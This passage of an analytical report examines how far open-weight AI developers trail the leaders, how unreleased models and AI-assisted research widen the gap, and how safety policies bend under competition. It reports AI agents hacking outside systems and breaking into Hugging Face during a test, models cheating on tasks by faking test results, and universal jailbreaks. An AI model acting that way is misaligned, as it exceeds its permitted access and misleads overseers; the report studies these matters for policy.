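| 3× | Common earlier estimate | 25 months | 10 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 12 months | 7 months |
| 60× | MIRI | 7 months | 5 months |

If computing power grows, Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gives an expected lag of seven months, and the ends of its interval give five and 12 months. Seven months is about what private tests show, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the efficiency estimates are so uncertain that the formula can fit almost any lag.

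The highest and lowest estimates measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held training data and model size fixed, so its estimate of 1.6 leaves out gains from better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the models that reached each capability level with the least computing so far. These models can benefit from what others have already discovered and from data written by stronger models. Using the estimate of 60 to explain why followers are so close is therefore partly circular.

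Efficiency gains may also help large developers more than small ones, which would make the short lag harder to explain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more computing in larger training runs, one of which was the switch to the transformer. In small experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Nobody has directly tested whether recent methods still favour larger runs at the scale where DeepSeek and OpenAI train.

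Several other explanations could shorten the lag:

- Followers borrow from the leaders. With a threefold saving from distillation, the expected lag falls from 10 months to about five at a yearly efficiency gain of 3, and from seven to about four at a gain of 10.
- Leaders spend much of their computing on customers. Anthropic's advantage over MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined was 11-fold in total but only about sevenfold in research and training.
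- Leaders don't always train the largest model they can. On Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took about a sixth of the computing used for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released six months earlier.
- Reasoning models brought an unusually large gain in efficiency, and followers copied the method within months.
- The true lag may be longer than the measured one, because public benchmarks overstate what followers' models can do and leaders may have better models that they haven't released.

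These explanations overlap. Better data, for example, raises the efficiency estimate, but followers also get better data through distillation, so adding up the effects would count some of them twice. Growth in the followers' computing power is the most certain explanation, because it follows from arithmetic as long as their computing power grows as fast as the leaders'. Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute between Chinese and American models has widened, though not dramatically, which suggests that the followers' computing power has grown nearly as fast.

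A leader planning a pause would want to know whether that growth will continue. Suppose the leader stops when the follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power. If the follower's computing power keeps growing fivefold a year, it catches up in about seven months if efficiency improves tenfold a year, or ten months if efficiency improves threefold. If a chip shortage stops the growth completely, catching up takes between one and two years. In practice, the shortage would take longer to slow the follower, which could run fewer experiments and put more of its existing chips into one large training run.

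## Unreleased models and AI-assisted research at the leading labs

Lags between public models understate what developers have, because they often have stronger models they have not yet released. In two well-documented cases, a follower's lag is two to four months longer when counted from the date the leader revealed its model rather than the date it released it. Leaders can also use unreleased models to speed up their own research. There is evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI have done so, but by December 2026 followers had not clearly fallen further behind.

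### How far ahead o3 was before its release

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, o3 has 147.3 points on the ECI, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released during those 117 days, has 142.0. At the frontier's pace since September 2024, a 5-point gap is four or five months of progress.

The table shows how long three open-weight models took to come close to o3 or pass it.

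| Open-weight model | Released | Score compared with o3 | Days after o3's release | Days after o3's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, July version | 25 July 2025 | 1.5 lower | 100 | 217 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 0.8 lower | 229 | 346 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 0.9 higher | 286 | 403 |

If catching up means scoring higher than o3, only Kimi K2.5 did so, over nine months after o3's release and over thirteen months after its announcement. But all three scores are within o3's margin of error. If the Qwen model counts as level with o3, the lag from the release was little more than three months. The definition of catching up changes the lag by 186 days, and the choice of starting date changes it by 117 days.

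The announcement is also an imperfect starting date. OpenAI must have had the model for some time before announcing it, which would make the true lag longer. OpenAI may also have improved o3 between December and April, so the December model may have been weaker than the April version that Epoch AI scored.

Still, the delay made followers seem closer. R1 was only 3 points behind o1, OpenAI's best public model, when DeepSeek released it in January 2025. But OpenAI had announced o3 a month earlier, and even DeepSeek's improved R1 from May was 5 points below o3.

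Followers also hold models back, though usually for less time. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights 11 days later, according to Axios. If the leader keeps a finished model private for *h* days and the follower does so for *f* days, the true lag is the public lag plus *h* − *f*.

### When followers matched Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it could attack software. Those organisations were to use it to secure their own systems. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

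Anthropic's best models had been improving by 13.6 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI. Mythos Preview, a private model, was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released to everyone in the same month, was only 1 point above the trend, so it was 4 to 5 points behind Mythos Preview.

The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro probably matched Mythos Preview in early November 2026, judging by its score on the Progress Index. The lag would be seven months counting from April, or five counting from June.

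Anthropic restricted the model because of its cybersecurity skills. In October, the best open-weight model was still 5 points behind it on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

The private lead over other American developers was much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. It scored 159.4, well within the margin of error of scaling01's estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's restriction kept Mythos Preview from followers, but within weeks they could buy access to a model about as capable.

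### Why withholding a model also prevents distillation

Distillation requires a model's answers, so followers cannot distil a model that only its developer can use. If the developer releases the model only to selected organisations, a follower might get access through one of them, but collecting millions of answers without being noticed would be much harder. Meanwhile, the leader can use the private model to write training data for its next models.

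When a developer announces a model but withholds it, followers still learn that its level of performance is possible, and sometimes roughly how the developer reached it. They can also distil a comparable model if a rival has released one, as OpenAI had with GPT-5.5 Pro. Every developer with a capability would need to withhold it to keep it from distillers for long.

How much time withholding a model gains depends on how followers catch up. If they need a model's outputs, they could not start copying Mythos-class models until one became public, and then took about five months. If they work independently, they took about seven months from April, and the restriction only made the lag look shorter when measured from public release. The dates fit both explanations. If Anthropic had waited until August to release Fable 5, and no rival had released a comparable model, a follower that needed outputs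 would have caught up in January 2027, while an independent one would still have caught up in November 2026. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing several models withheld for different lengths of time.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Developers can also use an unreleased model to help with their research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use AI agents to write code, run experiments and find errors in training runs. If these agents make research faster, the developer with the best private model could widen its lead over everyone else.

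The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

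The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a part in late 2025.

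The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. In the first case, part of the doubling is an artefact.

The best evidence of acceleration comes from unreleased models, which are missing from every lag measured from public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise not changed. Including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

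Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check most of it. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That suggests Anthropic thinks it knows things about AI research that its rivals do not, though a company would also have other reasons to keep such details private. METR took no payment for the work but received free use of Anthropic's models, and one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

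Even with this access, judging a private model can take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, finds it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Code output has grown much more than measured progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that each researcher gets more than twice as much done, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, research that depends on scarce chips would speed up less than the researchers do.

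### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that until June, the company's AI agents worked fewer hours in total than its researchers. By mid-August, the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

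In November OpenAI reported that in October the agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models.

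If a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks, and handing them over and checking the results took no time, agents that completed 23% of the work would let the researcher do 1/(1 − 0.23) = 1.3 times as much. Agents that completed 46% would raise this to 1.85 times. The real gain is smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and spend time correcting failures. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up by less than these measures, because the tasks that agents cannot do become the bottleneck and computing power is also a limit.

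By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although agents had automated parts of it. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

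A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described a much larger effect. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements may differ because agents improved in between, or because agents help with many steps without yet shortening the whole process. The incentives also differ, since finding a large speed-up in a safety report can oblige a company to add safeguards, while describing one in an interview makes the company look successful.

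METR and the two companies also measured different things. METR compared rates of improvement in finished models, OpenAI counted completed tasks, and Google looked at the whole research process. OpenAI's figures are compatible with Google's, since an agent can finish half of the short tasks without making the long experiments any faster. METR's estimate is the most relevant to the gap between developers, but it covers only one company. Google's case also shows that a developer can reach the frontier without a large speed-up from AI, since its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in the same month as the safety report.

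### Why faster research may not widen the gap

Developers behind the leader can use AI for research too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models and found that their abilities relevant to AI research are also growing fast. Any developer can rent such a model where its maker allows it, or run an open-weight one. The developer then has AI research assistants as good as the leader's were some months earlier.

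The longer the leader keeps its best assistant private, the more it gains. Suppose a new model raises research speed from 1.5 to 2 times the old rate, and the leader alone has it for two months. The leader then gains 0.5 × 2 = 1 month of progress, measured at the old rate. Such gains add up if the next model comes sooner and helps more, but a single two-month head start does not prevent rivals from catching up.

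Agents may even help followers more than leaders, because agents are best at well-specified tasks, and copying a method that already works is better specified than finding a new one. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A follower can skip some of that work by looking at what the leaders chose.

The cost of running agents favours the leading labs. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000. At the median rate, AI use by 100 researchers working 21 days a month would cost about $5 million, nearly a third of what MiniMax spent each month on computing for research and training in 2025. Cheaper open-weight models would lower the bill, but chips running agents can't be used for experiments at the same time.

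Faster progress across the field does not necessarily change how developers rank either. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures. Reasoning models appear to be the cause, having improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers behind the frontier copied the reasoning method within months, and their progress sped up too.

### What a widening gap would look like

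Backward-looking lags respond slowly when a leader accelerates. Suppose a follower is 7 ECI points behind the leader and both improve by 14 points a year, so the lag is six months. The leader then speeds up to 28 points a year while the follower continues at 14.

| Time since the leader sped up | Gap | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 7 points | 6 months | 6 months |
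| 6 months | 14 points | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 21 points | 9 months | 18 months |

For the first six months, the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached at its old speed, so the backward-looking lag stays the same while the gap in points doubles. A growing gap in points is therefore an earlier warning than a growing lag. It would have to last over several releases from both developers, because a single new model can change the gap by 5 points or more.

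There has been enough time since October 2025 for both signs to appear. A follower that was four months behind then and kept its old speed would have been about nine months behind by December 2026 if the leaders had doubled their speed, and about seven months behind if they had sped up by a factor of 1.4. Raschka measured a lag of three months. The gap in ECI points did not widen either. It averaged 8 in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind in September. If the leaders' public models did improve twice as fast as before, a three-month lag means that followers improved about 1.9 times as fast as before.

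Private tests fit this pattern less well. Their lag of roughly six to eight months is close to what would be expected from an acceleration of 1.4, but CAISI had already measured eight months in April 2026, and its next figure was lower. Lags in public scores also don't yet reflect the unreleased models behind METR's estimate. If Anthropic's internal models have pulled further ahead of its public ones, public scores will show the gap only when Anthropic releases those models.

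Better disclosure would reveal the private gap between developers sooner. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability benchmarks may miss how far companies have automated their research, and proposes metrics that directly track this automation and its effects. The most useful addition for measuring the gap between developers would be the date each developer first had a model at a given score, whether or not it released the model.

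Until then, the best available check is how long followers take to match each new model. Open-weight developers took about five or six months to match the leading closed models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 held the top score in early December 2026, so at that pace an open-weight developer should match it by about May 2027. If that takes until autumn, and later models take even longer to match, the leaders are probably pulling away.

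## How the leading developers behave under competition

Since 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all written into their safety policies that they may do less on safety if their rivals do less. But in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These steps set the companies back by only weeks, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do if safety required a delay of half a year.

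### Clauses about less careful rivals

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a plan for which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they then add. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company deploys a model that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, for example in biology or cybersecurity. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added an exception. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

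1. It must "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed".
2. It must "publicly acknowledge that we are making an adjustment".
3. It must find that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
4. It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

The fourth condition limits how far one careless release can lower OpenAI's safeguards. But if every developer had such a clause, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and objections that the same update made testing for disinformation voluntary. Google DeepMind included a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

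As of December 2026, no developer is known to have used such a clause, and OpenAI would have had to announce doing so. OpenAI arguably could have used its clause in the summer of 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with very weak safeguards.

A company can also become less careful without invoking a clause that allows it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is unclear whether competition was the reason.

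### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic's change went further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That promise did not depend on what other developers did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a list of measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and a list of stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

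The reasoning in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is close to the selection argument. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The July version adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise because it expected the selection argument to apply in the future.

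Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. Tests were too ambiguous to prove that a model had crossed a danger threshold, so they did little to persuade others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND had reported that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". By contrast, Anthropic had put its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place "at reasonable costs", so the alignment tax had been bearable up to that point.

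An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outside observers considered the rewrite a broken commitment, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises could be trusted. That loss of trust makes joint restraint harder, because each company must trust the others to keep their word when doing so becomes difficult.

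The new policy still contains promises about competitors, mostly concerning "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or that roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Condition | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has or will soon have such a model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
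| Rivals are careful | "Strong evidence that all competitors" with such models, now or soon, can make that case | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| A rival has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" of a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race with a careless rival, the case the selection argument describes. Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the promises do not cover. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and the trust that oversees it must approve. The second promise also becomes less likely to apply as the number of developers grows, since a single careless competitor cancels it.

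These promises may soon matter. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic did not name those models or say when they would arrive, and that it was still "evaluating the implications". Neither promise to delay clearly applies. OpenAI was within a point of Anthropic on the ECI in September and also uses AI agents for research, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that nobody else will soon build such a model. It would also need strong evidence about the safeguards of every competitor that might build one.

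Anthropic's smaller revisions in 2026 tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April it let its oversight trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it restricted access to completely unredacted reports, which all staff with regular clearance had been entitled to see, to a group of at least 200 employees. It also narrowed the automated-research threshold, which is no longer met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes.

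The quality of the safety work varies too. *METR's Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. But in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

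### Restraint by individual companies

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is one example of a leader giving up sales for safety. Moonshot, a follower, gave up some capability by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in October 2026.

Moonshot sacrificed little performance. Its previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept over four-fifths of the improvement. It was also the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Progress Index in early December. Moonshot took this measure without losing its position, as one would expect if the alignment tax was small.

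Outside inspection has also spread. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

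Inspection costs little, but it matters for competition. In the economic models, restraint often fails because firms cannot see whether the others are holding back. METR now works inside both developers that led the ECI in September. It can't share their secrets, but it could tell the public whether each is keeping its promises.

### Proposals to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. He feared that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

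Under the plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. That is longer than any recent estimate of the open-weight lag, so American companies would lose their lead if they took that much time, unless they got China to slow down too.

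*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier AI development. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported that major developers backed the call while policymakers' reactions were mixed. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal. A joint slowdown tends to preserve the developers' ranking, so Musk's support is more surprising than Amodei's because SpaceX's xAI was about 6 ECI points behind, although expressing support does not commit a developer to slowing down.

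The companies may not be legally free to make such an agreement, even though having so few developers makes one easier to negotiate. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on.

The nearest thing to an agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. The heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent auditor, and a board committee that oversees the other three layers. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety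 standards.

The accord covers all five American developers that were within 8 points of the top of the ECI in September, but none of the three Chinese ones. It creates no legal duties. Basu reported that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". None of its four layers limits how fast anyone may advance, so a company can comply fully while still racing its competitors.

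On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly AI may improve AI, and pace the frontier as a whole. Anthropic took two steps on its own, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. It also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

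The difference between 14 and 90 days gives a rough idea of how much competition still constrains Anthropic. Suppose a new model raises research speed from 1.5 to 2 times the old rate. Anthropic would then lose 0.5 × 14 = 7 days of progress at the old rate by waiting 14 days to use it, and 45 days of progress by waiting 90. Anthropic accepted the 14-day wait on its own but wants the 90-day wait only if it applies to everyone.

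The training delay is the step that hurts Anthropic's competitive position more. Six weeks is nearly half the 93 days by which open-weight models trailed in early December. If the whole delay carried over to the release date, Anthropic could also lose the top position to OpenAI or Google. Investors did not seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. A few days later, it was too early to know whether rivals would match the delay or use it to get ahead.

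Amodei thinks good practices can spread through competition too. When a responsible practice leads someone to join Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But OpenAI added its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic made its own policy depend more on other developers, so developers may copy exceptions as readily as safeguards.

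### Whether safer models are losing ground

The selection argument predicts that developers who take more care will lose out over time. One relevant measure is how often models cheat on their tasks. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published results for 25 test scenarios.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
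| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two models that cheated least come from the two developers that led the ECI in September. This would be surprising if dishonesty gave models a large competitive advantage. But customers dislike a coding agent that fakes its test results, so making a model cheat less may improve the product. In that case the alignment tax is zero or negative, and honest models should win under the selection argument. The results are weak evidence about safeguards that customers don't want to pay for.

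A single set of results can't show whether the market rewards care, because market selection happens over time. Low cheating rates among the leading companies could mean that it does, or that rich companies can afford care until poorer ones catch up. Google's two models differ almost as much as the best and worst models in the table, so a company's general attitude to safety can't by itself explain the results. A better test would repeat the same scenarios on each new generation of models and compare the results with changes in market share.

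Market-share figures give the selection argument some support. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2, was one of the five developers. One investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests.

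Price seems to be the main reason for this popularity. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that the cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. At that price, a model has to process 50 times as much text to earn the same amount, so ranking models by use exaggerates how much revenue the leaders are losing. OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. Still, a developer that spends nothing on safeguards can charge slightly less, and customers with routine work evidently do not insist on the most careful supplier.

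### Safeguards on followers' models

Developers behind the leaders often have much weaker safeguards. In SaferAI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks and none of the biology tasks that could help make weapons, The Next Web reported. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test. Z.ai also published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

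Better safeguards on open-weight models would help only partly, because users can strip out the refusals. Removing dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did, is harder to reverse because users must teach the model the missing skill. The nonprofit Far.ai also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These prompts get around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The developer of a closed model can fix such weaknesses for all users, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

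Regulation does little to close this gap. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing cybersecurity risks covers certain closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones. China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. The US and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them respond to an accident but doesn't set a common standard for safeguards.

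### How long the leaders' restraint lasts

When a leading developer restricts a model to prevent misuse, a follower can undo that protection by releasing an equally capable model without safeguards. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October, so a leader that withholds a dangerous hacking ability gives others about half a year to repair their software. The delay helps only if they can make the repairs in that time. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that hospitals can't adapt within a week, as criminals can.

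Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believes that systems which stop one attack can later prevent millions, though Papadatos considers this exaggerated.

If the danger of losing control of AI begins at a capability level no developer has reached, a follower six months behind can't cause it yet, however careless it is. The leader can therefore prevent it by holding back for as long as its lead lasts. Anthropic's promise to delay lapses at about the same time, because it applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead.
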